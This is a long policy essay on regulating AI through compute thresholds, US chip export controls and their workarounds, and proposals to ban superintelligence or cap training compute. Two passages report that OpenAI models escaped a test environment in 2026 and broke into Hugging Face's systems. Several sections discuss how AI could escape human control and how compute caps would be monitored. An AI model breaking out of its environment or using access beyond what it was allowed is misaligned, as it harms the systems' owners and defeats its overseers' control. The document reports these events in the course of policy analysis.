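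Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a firm that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A firm could therefore use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to adapt it, which is above the Act's threshold, without taking on the duties of a provider. Meta would remain responsible for the original model, but not for what the firm had added.

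The count also leaves out the computing a model uses when it answers. A model can perform better if it works through a problem at length or tries several answers and picks the best. Late in 2024 there were reports that ever larger training runs were no longer bringing worthwhile gains, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how OpenAI's GPT-4.5 added to these doubts when it disappointed many people in early 2025. Erben and colleagues exclude the computing spent on answers because it happens after the developer has finished the model. This makes the count simpler but omits one of the main ways models have improved.

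Models below the threshold could grow in popularity, much as hybrids do in Smith's model of a British petrol-car ban. It is hard to tell whether developers already aim to stay just below it. Ito and Sallee could show that Japanese carmakers aimed for weight limits because the weight of every car was on record. Few developers publish their training compute, and estimates of it are off by an average factor of 2.2, which is too rough to show a cluster just below 10^25 floating-point operations.

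### The American lines

American lawmakers have set their lines ten times higher than the EU and have usually added a test of money.

| Rule | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Models above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 | Models above 10^26 that cost more than $100 million to train | Vetoed in September 2024 |
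| California's SB 53 | Models above 10^26, with the heaviest duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million a year | In force since January 2026 |

The executive order required developers to tell the government about planned training runs and share the results of safety tests. Unusually, its training-compute threshold varied with the kind of harm and was lower for biology. A model trained on genetic sequences could help someone design a pathogen even if its training used a thousandth of the computing of a leading chatbot.

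California's SB 1047 would have made developers take precautions against catastrophic harm and let the state's attorney general sue them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and argued that smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. But SB 53, which he signed a year later, uses the same compute threshold. It mainly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents, so covering the wrong model does less harm.

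SB 53 also counts the computing used for later fine-tuning towards the total. Zhang Ying (2026), in the Chinese publication *Internet Law Review*, sees this as a move towards regulating the training process itself. The rule closes part of the gap left by reusing existing models. If a developer starts from a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and adds 3 × 10^25, the total is above the threshold. The gap remains for distillation, because the student is a separate model.

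The money tests reduce the burden on small firms, but they add a second way to avoid the full duties. A new company with little revenue can train a model above 10^26 with investors' money and face only the lighter duties of SB 53. A test based on the cost of training has other problems. The price of computing falls by a factor of about 1.35 a year, so a fixed sum buys more operations each year. Developers could also argue about whether salaries and failed experiments count. Estimates vary widely even for the simple case of a 10^25 run. The European Commission puts the cost in the tens of millions, and Erben and colleagues put it at about $7 million.

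### Regulating developers instead of models

The revenue test in SB 53 is a step towards regulating large developers as companies, rather than regulating individual models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for this in a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They suggest applying the rules to any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research and development, for example $1 billion a year. The company would have to show that it manages its risks properly across all its work, much as a bank must, and the regulator would not need to decide where one model ends and the next begins.

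This would deal with several of the gaps above. A company that distils its own large model into a small one would stay covered because it has still paid for the large one. It would also stay covered if it spent its money on having its models generate longer answers instead of on longer training runs.

The approach also covers unreleased models. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zhang argues it is unclear whether the Act's duties applied to them, because OpenAI had not put them on the market. A rule covering the company would have applied either way.

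Spending is a less direct proxy for risk than compute. A retailer might spend $1 billion a year on AI for warehouses and recommendations without creating any catastrophic risk, so regulators would also need to check what the money is for. A company could also split its research among subsidiaries or partners, though tax and competition authorities already have methods for counting such groups together.

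A strong model from a company that spends little is a harder problem. A small firm that distils a rival's model would fall below thresholds for both computing and spending, since it needs little computing or money.

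## American export bans on advanced AI chips

Rules on training compute or company spending leave developers free to buy as many chips as they can afford. The United States has also tried to control who gets the chips. Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence to sell China any AI chip above set performance thresholds. Until recently, officials reviewed applications with a "presumption of denial", meaning they expected to refuse them. This is the closest AI rule in force to a sales ban on petrol cars. Unlike a petrol ban, which is meant to cut everyone's emissions, it is meant to hold back one country, and American firms may buy whatever chips they like.

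The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which is in charge of the bans, argued in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that AI models trained on advanced chips can improve weapons and surveillance, and that China wants them to overtake the American military. A chip's speed is an indirect measure of that danger, since the chip has to be used to train a strong model, and the model has to improve a weapon.

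The ban also covers chips that never pass through America. It applies to chips made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment, according to Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls*. This matters because Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, sells chips made by TSMC, a Taiwanese company.

### Three ways to measure a chip

AI chips do enormous numbers of simple calculations at once. They can do more per second on short numbers (8 binary digits, or bits) than on long ones (16 bits), so a plain count of calculations would depend on the format. Total processing performance (TPP) corrects for this:

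TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

The regulator calculates total processing performance (TPP) for every number format the chip supports and takes the highest result. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and multiplying 989.5 by 16 gives a TPP of 15,832. The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so the result is the same. The 2022 rule set the threshold at 4,800.

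Interconnect speed is how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Developers spread the training of a large model over thousands of chips, which must combine their results at every step, so slow links delay training. The 2022 rule covered only chips that could also transfer 600 gigabytes a second or more (ArentFox Schiff, *Summary of ECCN Changes*, 2022). Nvidia's older A100 was just over the TPP threshold, at 4,992, and exactly at the interconnect threshold.

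Performance density, which the regulator added in 2023, is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimetres. The H100 has 814 square millimetres of this silicon, so its density is 19.4. A higher density usually means a more modern and energy-efficient chip.

### Chips made to fit the rules

The 2022 rules restricted only chips that exceeded limits on both calculating speed and link speed, so Nvidia could comply by lowering one of the two. For the Chinese market, it made the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with the same calculating speed but a link slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about two months, using specially written code to make up for the slower link.

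Officials decided that such chips were nearly as good for training as the banned ones. In October 2023 they dropped the interconnect test, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A data-centre chip now needed a full licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density was at least 5.92.

The density test was meant to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. If Nvidia cut the H100's design into four, each quarter would have a TPP of 3,958, below 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4, so it would need a licence. Cutting the design into ten would reduce each piece's TPP to 1,583, just under the lower limit. Nvidia could not put the ten pieces back on one circuit board, because the regulator adds up the TPP of everything on a board, and connecting ten separate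 boards would be slow and expensive.

| Chip | TPP | Interconnect (GB per second) | Density | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Free | Licence |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | Free | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Free | Free |

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, stayed under the new limits. A second tier of the 2023 rule required advance notice to the government for chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 is 32 points below the TPP threshold in the first pair and 0.3 below the density threshold in the second. Nvidia achieved this by switching off most of the processing circuits in an H100-type chip. CSET notes that the regulator counts the whole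 area of the silicon, so switching off circuits lowers the density as well as the TPP.

But the H20 kept its fast memory, which none of the three measures covered. When a model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for every token. The H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes a second and the H100 reads 3,350, so a model that takes up 70 gigabytes can produce at most 57 tokens a second for one user on an H20 and 48 on an H100. The H20 could therefore be faster at this job, despite having only 15 per cent of the H100's TPP. As developers came to rely on models that reason at length before answering, generating tokens took up more of their computing.

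The 2023 rule was easier on chips not "designed or marketed" for data centres, to avoid catching ordinary gaming hardware. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card had a TPP above 4,800 and needed government clearance for sale to China, so Nvidia released the 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700. Japanese carmakers similarly added a few kilograms to cars to reach a weight class with an easier standard.

### From a ban to a licence with a charge

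The H20 became the main subject of dispute in 2025. The Trump administration stopped its sale to China in April and allowed it again three months later (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December, President Trump said he would also allow the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, 15,832, more than three times the threshold in force since 2022.

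The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the export licensing rules in January. Officials now consider applications case by case if a chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, which the rule gives as an example, has a TPP of about 20,900. Officials appear to have set the limits to fit products already on sale rather than basing them on an estimate of what would be dangerous.

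| Data-centre chip | Examples | American rule on sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| TPP below 1,600 | Nvidia L2 | Usually no licence |
| TPP below 21,000 and memory below 6,500 GB per second | H20, H200, MI325X | Licence, decided case by case |
| Anything faster | Nvidia's Blackwell chips | Licence, presumption of denial |

The seller must show that the sale will not make American customers wait longer for their chips, and an independent American laboratory must test each shipment. Total sales to China of a chip such as the H200 may not exceed half the number sold in the United States. The buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely.

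The government also takes a 25 per cent charge. The American constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collects the charge as an import tariff when the chips arrive from Taiwan on their way to China. This makes the policy a little more like a tax than a ban, but the rate does not depend on the harm a chip might do in Chinese hands.

American approval of AI chip exports to China has led to few sales. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that companies applied to sell 3.4 million chips and that officials had approved just over a quarter of them by May. The records were marked "Approved, not shipped". In July a senior Commerce official told Congress that very few Nvidia H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

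By then China's government was the main obstacle. It wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology, and it runs its own system of import licences. In August it let ByteDance and Tencent take their first H200s, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping them, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Reuters, 2026). Reuters also reports that about 600,000 H200s are in Hong Kong waiting for Chinese approval. That is hard to reconcile with the sales figure, because even at $20,000 a chip, $2.4 billion buys only 120,000. Either Nvidia counted most of the sales in other quarters or one of the numbers is wrong.

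### Smuggling, subsidiaries and rented chips

Nobody knows how many banned chips have reached China illegally. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing in 2025 for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand arrived in 2024, with a middle figure of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, they would have added about as much TPP as the million or so H20s that analysts think Nvidia sold legally in China that year.

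The largest known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia. American prosecutors are investigating whether it diverted Nvidia chips to China. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reports that Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and may have gone on elsewhere. The Commerce Department opened its own inquiry in 2024, and no charges have been announced in the two years since.

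Some chips reached Chinese companies without being smuggled. Since 2023 the rules have required a licence to sell a restricted chip to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce a later rule on worldwide chip sales, and some sellers took this to mean that subsidiaries outside China no longer needed licences. One industry source told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips may have reached Chinese-linked firms this way, according to The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole*. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the licence requirement applied throughout (Quartz, 2026). Its 2026 guidance let data centres keep the chips they already had.

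Renting advanced chips stayed legal for longer than buying them. Under the 2023 rules, officials would probably have stopped Alibaba's Saudi subsidiary from buying H100s, but Alibaba could have rented time on the same chips from a cloud company. A rule announced in November 2026, which Tang reports took effect immediately, requires foreign data centres that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran and some other countries to identify who is using their chips. It also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

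A rented chip is easier to control than one that has been sold, because the owner can see who is using it and cut them off. If the worry is military use, renting chips to identified customers might be safer than a ban that pushes buyers towards smugglers or Huawei. But this would only work if data-centre owners checked their customers carefully, which they have a financial incentive not to do.

### Chinese chips and American models' answers

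The United States also restricts sales to China of the machines that make advanced chips, and persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to do the same. These restrictions have limited Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, more than the rules on what Nvidia may sell to China have. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimated that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

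Chinese developers can make up for some of the computing power they lack through distillation, which means training their models on the answers of stronger American ones. The chip rules do not affect this, because the American companies generate the answers on their own chips.

In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, of "industrial-scale" distillation. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In talks in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026). One American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people who know the Chinese developers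 called it one factor among several.

The American official has an interest in this explanation, since it means the chip ban worked and someone cheated. The public evidence doesn't settle whether it is correct. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had obtained more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2 per cent of the text that DeepSeek used to train V3. That is too little to replace the main training run, but it could matter a great deal in the later stages, when developers use far fewer, carefully chosen examples to teach a model to reason and use tools.

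### Did the ban slow Chinese AI?

Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compared scores on standard tests and put the best model that anyone can download, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, about three months behind the best closed model available to the public.

A three-month lag is a much smaller gap than the one between data centres. Training runs grow 4.5-fold a year and methods improve threefold, so the leading developers' effective compute grows about 13.5-fold a year. At that rate, a three-month lag is less than a twofold difference in effective compute. Colossus 2 is 14 times the size of Horinger, which would put a Chinese developer about a year behind if only data centre size mattered.

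One reading is that the ban limited the input it named and did much less to the result. Chinese developers used the chips they were allowed, rented others, wrote more efficient code and learned from American models. Raschka's comparison supports this in another way. The best American model that anyone can download, from Amazon, is about six months behind the leaders, although Amazon can buy any chip it wants. Access to chips clearly isn't the only thing that determines who is ahead. (Amazon may have kept a better model to itself.)

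The other reading is that the gap would be even smaller, or would have closed, if Chinese companies could buy the chips freely. The applications for 3.4 million chips show that they wanted them. The ban also takes time to work, because chips already sold stay useful for years, just as old petrol cars stay on the road after a sales ban. Nvidia sold H800s to China legally until late 2023.

Test scores also don't measure how a chip shortage limits the amount of AI a country can use. A developer can train an excellent model but lack the chips to run it for hundreds of millions of people, or to run thousands of copies on research. If military strength depends on how much AI a country can run, the 7 per cent figure is more worrying for China than the three-month one.

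Because researchers cannot observe China without the export bans, they could instead compare Chinese developers with one another. If a shortage of chips is holding back the companies that depend on Huawei, ByteDance should pull ahead of them, since it has large data centres abroad. Researchers could also track the gap between American and Chinese models as American data centres grow. If compute is decisive, the gap should widen over the next two years. If it stays at three months, the first reading becomes much more likely. If developers published their training compute, researchers could tell whether a model is good because it used many chips or because its makers used few chips well.

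The November rule on rented chips is the cleanest test so far, since it cuts off a large supply at a known date. If Chinese developers relied on data centres in Malaysia, their new models should start to fall further behind during 2027. But American companies are also tightening their defences against distillation, and either change could cause a slowdown. Records of how many chips each Chinese developer was renting before November would help to distinguish the two causes, and the rule requires data centres to collect some of that information.

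## Proposals to ban superintelligence or cap the computing power behind it

The American chip bans aim to hold back China, but some politicians and researchers want to restrict every developer, including American ones, because they think superintelligence could escape human control whoever built it. Their proposals differ in what the law would forbid. A bill in the US Congress would outlaw AI systems with certain abilities. A draft international agreement would outlaw large training runs and large unsupervised groups of chips. A California bill would instead limit the share of computing power that developers can use for research, and make them wait before using a new model in that research.

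| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Draft international agreement | California's SB 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What becomes illegal | Systems that match people across a broad range of tasks, or have a "precursor" trait | Training above 10^24 FLOP, more than 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites, and research towards superintelligence | Spending more than a set share of computing on research, or using a new model for research too soon |
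| Who must comply | Everyone in the United States | Everyone in the countries that join | Developers that spend over $1 billion a year on frontier research |
| Penalty | Up to 20 years in prison, "corporate death penalty" | Sanctions, then stronger measures | Fines |

### A ban defined by ability

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced their bill in September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, counts a system as artificial superintelligence if it meets either of two definitions. The first covers systems whose abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to have such abilities. The second covers systems that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing or undermining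 the American government.

The bill would also ban any system with one or more of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics" that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). One is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Others include deceiving people, helping design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and modifying the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even for use inside a company.

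These definitions contain no limit on computing power and name no type of model. In that respect the ban resembles the EU's 2035 limit on car emissions.

The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before building an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

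Some employees of AI companies support the ban. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path.

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office notes in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised to stop or pause if their technology outgrew their safeguards. Casar argues that no other industry regulates itself by its own tolerance for risk.

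### Systems the definition may already cover

The bill's phrase "match or exceed" would also ban AI that only equals humans, usually called "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). On the day Sanders and Casar announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If a court ruled that Astra is AGI, the bill would outlaw a product already on sale.

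The precursor traits cause a similar problem. Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, notes that the bill's sponsors described today's models in their press release as able to hack into computers and automate AI research. In November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lawyers could argue over whether that speedup counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill also covers systems that automate it.

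Read literally, the bill could apply to someone who has downloaded an open model with hacking skills, because it bans possession and its criminal penalties extend to reckless violations. The sponsors probably do not intend this, since Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems. A workable version would need to set a level for each trait, such as which hacking tasks a system must be able to complete to fall under the ban.

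The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has responded to the objection that superintelligence is too vaguely defined to ban. According to Resistbot's petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, he argues that laws often regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late. This is a good reply to the complaint about vagueness, but it does not help a developer deciding whether to start a training run, because nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists. A carmaker knows whether it is building a petrol car, but an AI developer could commit a crime by building a model that turns out more capable than expected.

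Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would set up a federal testing programme for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, uses a narrower definition. It defines superintelligence partly by "superhuman" cognitive performance and long-term autonomous operation, according to the summary on Congress Docket. A ban using this definition would not cover a model that only matches people. It would also leave less time between a system becoming illegal and becoming dangerous, so people who fear a sudden loss of control have a reason to prefer the broader wording.

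The Sanders-Casar bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, and it lapses when that Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Casar now wants a "skinny bill" in the next Congress, aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems that then repeat the process. The September bill uses that term once, without defining it.

### The British bill

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Bill on 8 September 2026. It would ban developing, deploying and operating artificial superintelligence systems (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement.

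Sobel used a procedure that lets a backbench MP argue for a new law in a short speech. Such bills rarely pass without government support, and the government said this one was not the right approach. In an answer for the Foreign Office on the UK Parliament's page *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lord Wood said government policy was to regulate most AI systems "at the point of use" through existing regulators.

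Regulation at the point of use is close to an outcome-based rule. For example, a medical regulator can judge an AI tool by how well it diagnoses patients. But this approach works badly for systems that cause harm before deployment, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke out of a test in July. Supporters of a ban worry mainly about such systems.

### A numerical limit, with inspectors

A limit on computing avoids the argument about what counts as superintelligence. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed such a limit three years ago, borrowing from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The most detailed version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that has long warned about superintelligence. There, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial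 Superintelligence*, proposed that the United States and China lead a coalition to enforce two limits:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Anyone who wants to use between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs approval, and inspectors monitor the run.

Smaller training runs would need no permission. The ban would begin at a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so training DeepSeek's V3, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, would have been illegal. People could keep using existing models, and the draft exempts specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

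The draft also bans groups of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The table shows how long groups of different sizes would take to reach each limit if the chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers.

| Number of H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
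| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days |

An unmonitored group of 16 chips could therefore break the approval rule within weeks, but would take years to train a banned model. Training on 8-bit numbers could halve these times. Grunewald and Fist's low estimate is that smugglers took 10,000 chips into China in 2024. Anyone who hid that many could train a model at the banned level in three days, so the coalition would have to find chips that companies have already bought as well as track new ones.

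Intelligence agencies and police would search for hidden chips using sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Inspectors would then need continuing physical access to the chips, at least until engineers develop tamper-resistant on-chip monitoring. They would first have to determine whether a data centre is training a new model or only running an existing one. Scher and colleagues reject a voluntary register because each side would assume that the other was hiding chips.

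Enforcing a cap on computing power would be much harder than enforcing a ban on petrol cars, since cars have to appear on public roads. But it would be easier than checking for most forbidden software, because advanced chips come from very few factories and thousands of them together draw a lot of power.

If a country broke the rules or refused to join, the coalition would respond with export controls, diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could then escalate to other ways of disrupting the project. The draft compares this with past interventions against countries that broke arms-control agreements. The amount of force used would depend on the coalition's members, and a threat of force against a nuclear power would not be very credible.

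### How the limits would have to tighten

Scher and colleagues assume that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same margin of safety, the coalition would have to cut the limit of 16 unmonitored chips to about 5 after one year and about 2 after two years. After about three and a half years, the limit would be equivalent to a single RTX 4090 gaming card. Inspectors would then have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable.

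If the coalition instead left the cap at 10^24 FLOP, then in a little over four years developers could legally match a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today. A single discovery could also close much of that gap at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

The draft therefore bans research that advances towards superintelligence, although it calls restricting research "normally a bad idea". It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research. Intelligence agencies would watch these people, officials would interview them, and whistleblowers could report secret work. Inspectors would also check that legal training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research.

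This is now the weakest part of the plan, because AI does a growing share of the research. The draft would let people keep using existing models, and officials cannot interview a model about a secret project as they can its user. Scher and colleagues argued in 2025 that governments had to stop before AI could substantially automate its own development, and acknowledged that controlling the use of models would need more invasive measures. If METR's estimate is right, that point is close or has already passed, and limits on training alone would no longer be enough.

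A cap with a start date would also create a rush like the one in the American model of a petrol-car ban. AI models trained before the date would stay legal and become more valuable afterwards, so every developer would have a reason to train the largest model it could before then. Governments could reduce the rush by keeping the date secret or imposing a temporary freeze during the negotiations, but both would be difficult in an agreement that needs public support in many countries.

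### California's limit on research

Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, in California on 7 December 2026. Its sponsors are the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. SB 27 would slow the process that leads to superintelligence but would not ban any model.

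SB 27 has two main rules, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analyzing SB 27*. From 1 April 2027, the largest developers could use only a set percentage of their computing power for frontier research and development, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents that do research. They would also have to wait for a set time after finishing a new model before using it to help build the next one. The bill leaves both the percentage and the waiting time blank.

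If the waiting time is six months, a developer that finishes a model on 1 June may sell access to it, test it and use it for safety work at once, but cannot use it to automate frontier research until 1 December. The wait starts when the developer last changed the model's parameters. Read literally, this means that retraining a model to fix a flaw would restart the wait, so developers might put off small repairs, including safety repairs.

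The rules apply to developers that have trained a model above 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year. They must publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power. From July 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services could impose other limits on the pace of progress or require a minimum share of computing power for safety.

A cap on the percentage of chips used for research allows research to grow with the company. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, uses 60,000 of them for research, and faces a cap of 30 per cent. It must halve its research chips to 30,000. If it owns 300,000 chips a year later, it may use 90,000 for research, more than before the cap. The cap also favours developers with many customers, because every chip that serves customers increases the number allowed for research. A company could run a free service at a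 loss partly to raise that number.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, endorses SB 27, though a year ago he would not have, for fear that the state would carry it out badly or too aggressively. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also spoken in favour of the bill. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *RTFB* that the pseudonymous AI commentator Roon worries about caps set as a fraction of computing but supports other parts of the bill.

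### Ways round the California bill

The most detailed published criticism of the bill comes from some of its strongest supporters. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, have advised the Secure AI Project on the bill. Their main worry is that both rules cover only models above 10^25 FLOP. Developers could do their research with smaller models to avoid the waiting time, and perhaps the cap, and might escape the rules entirely, because only research on models above 10^25 FLOP counts towards the $1 billion.

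The forecasters think that a new model below 10^25 FLOP can probably already beat the older, larger models that would remain available under the waiting time. For that to be true, progress would have to be much faster than the historical trend. If training efficiency triples each year, a model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP would match one trained six months earlier with about 1.7 × 10^25, but leading developers were training models above 10^26 in 2025. The worry is therefore reasonable only if progress has sped up greatly or developers can distil their large models into small ones. Both are plausible, and removing the exemption for small models would have little downside, since the rules would still apply only to the biggest companies.

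The bill counts computing in operations and lets each developer choose how to measure them. An H100 chip does twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Suppose a company uses 50 chips for research on 16-bit numbers and 50 to serve customers on 8-bit numbers. Research then uses half of its chips but only a third of its operations. Under a 40 per cent cap on research, the company would break the rule if measured by chips and comply if measured by operations. The American export rules avoid this problem by multiplying operations by the number of bits. The state could require the same method or count hours of chip use.

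Independent checks on the published reports would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and the state could not audit the figures itself before then. In the EU's first carbon market, a price collapse revealed that the cap was based on bad data. California's cap would have no price to reveal whether developers had understated their research.

Developers could also avoid the wait by outsourcing the research. A start-up could use a new model for AI research as soon as it went on sale, while the company that made it had to wait. If the start-up then sold its discoveries to that company, the waiting period would have little effect.

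The penalties are fines of up to $1 million per violation per day or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The bill has not yet specified the percentage, which matters more because a company that spends several billion dollars on research could accept a fine of $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, to stay ahead.

Lifland and colleagues hope that the bill could gain a year or so, which they call "quite optimistic". They fear that it would come too late, since their median forecasts for AI that outperforms the best human researchers all fall in 2027. Laws that California passes in an ordinary session take effect the following January unless two-thirds of each house vote to treat them as urgent, so a start in April 2027 would need that level of support. According to Mowshowitz, a more drastic bill, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium.

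Congress could also override the state. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). The draft's sponsors have not yet formally introduced it.

### The case for a ban before any harm

Most safety rules improve through failure, as when regulators tighten a car standard after engineers study a crash. Scher and colleagues argue that this cannot work for superintelligence, because an AI system able to disempower humanity permanently might do so the first time its developers lost control of it. Nobody would then be left to measure the damage or improve the rule.

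They also argue that nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous ability, so a limit at the estimated danger point would probably be in the wrong place. They therefore propose a cap far below the largest existing models, because a limit set too high could do irreversible harm, while one set too low would delay some benefits. They agree that bans are usually a poor way to deal with dangerous technologies, but make an exception for superintelligence.

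The strength of the argument depends partly on the chance of catastrophe. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences put at least a 10 per cent chance on an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at 10 to 25 per cent. These are opinions, and there are no past cases to check them against.

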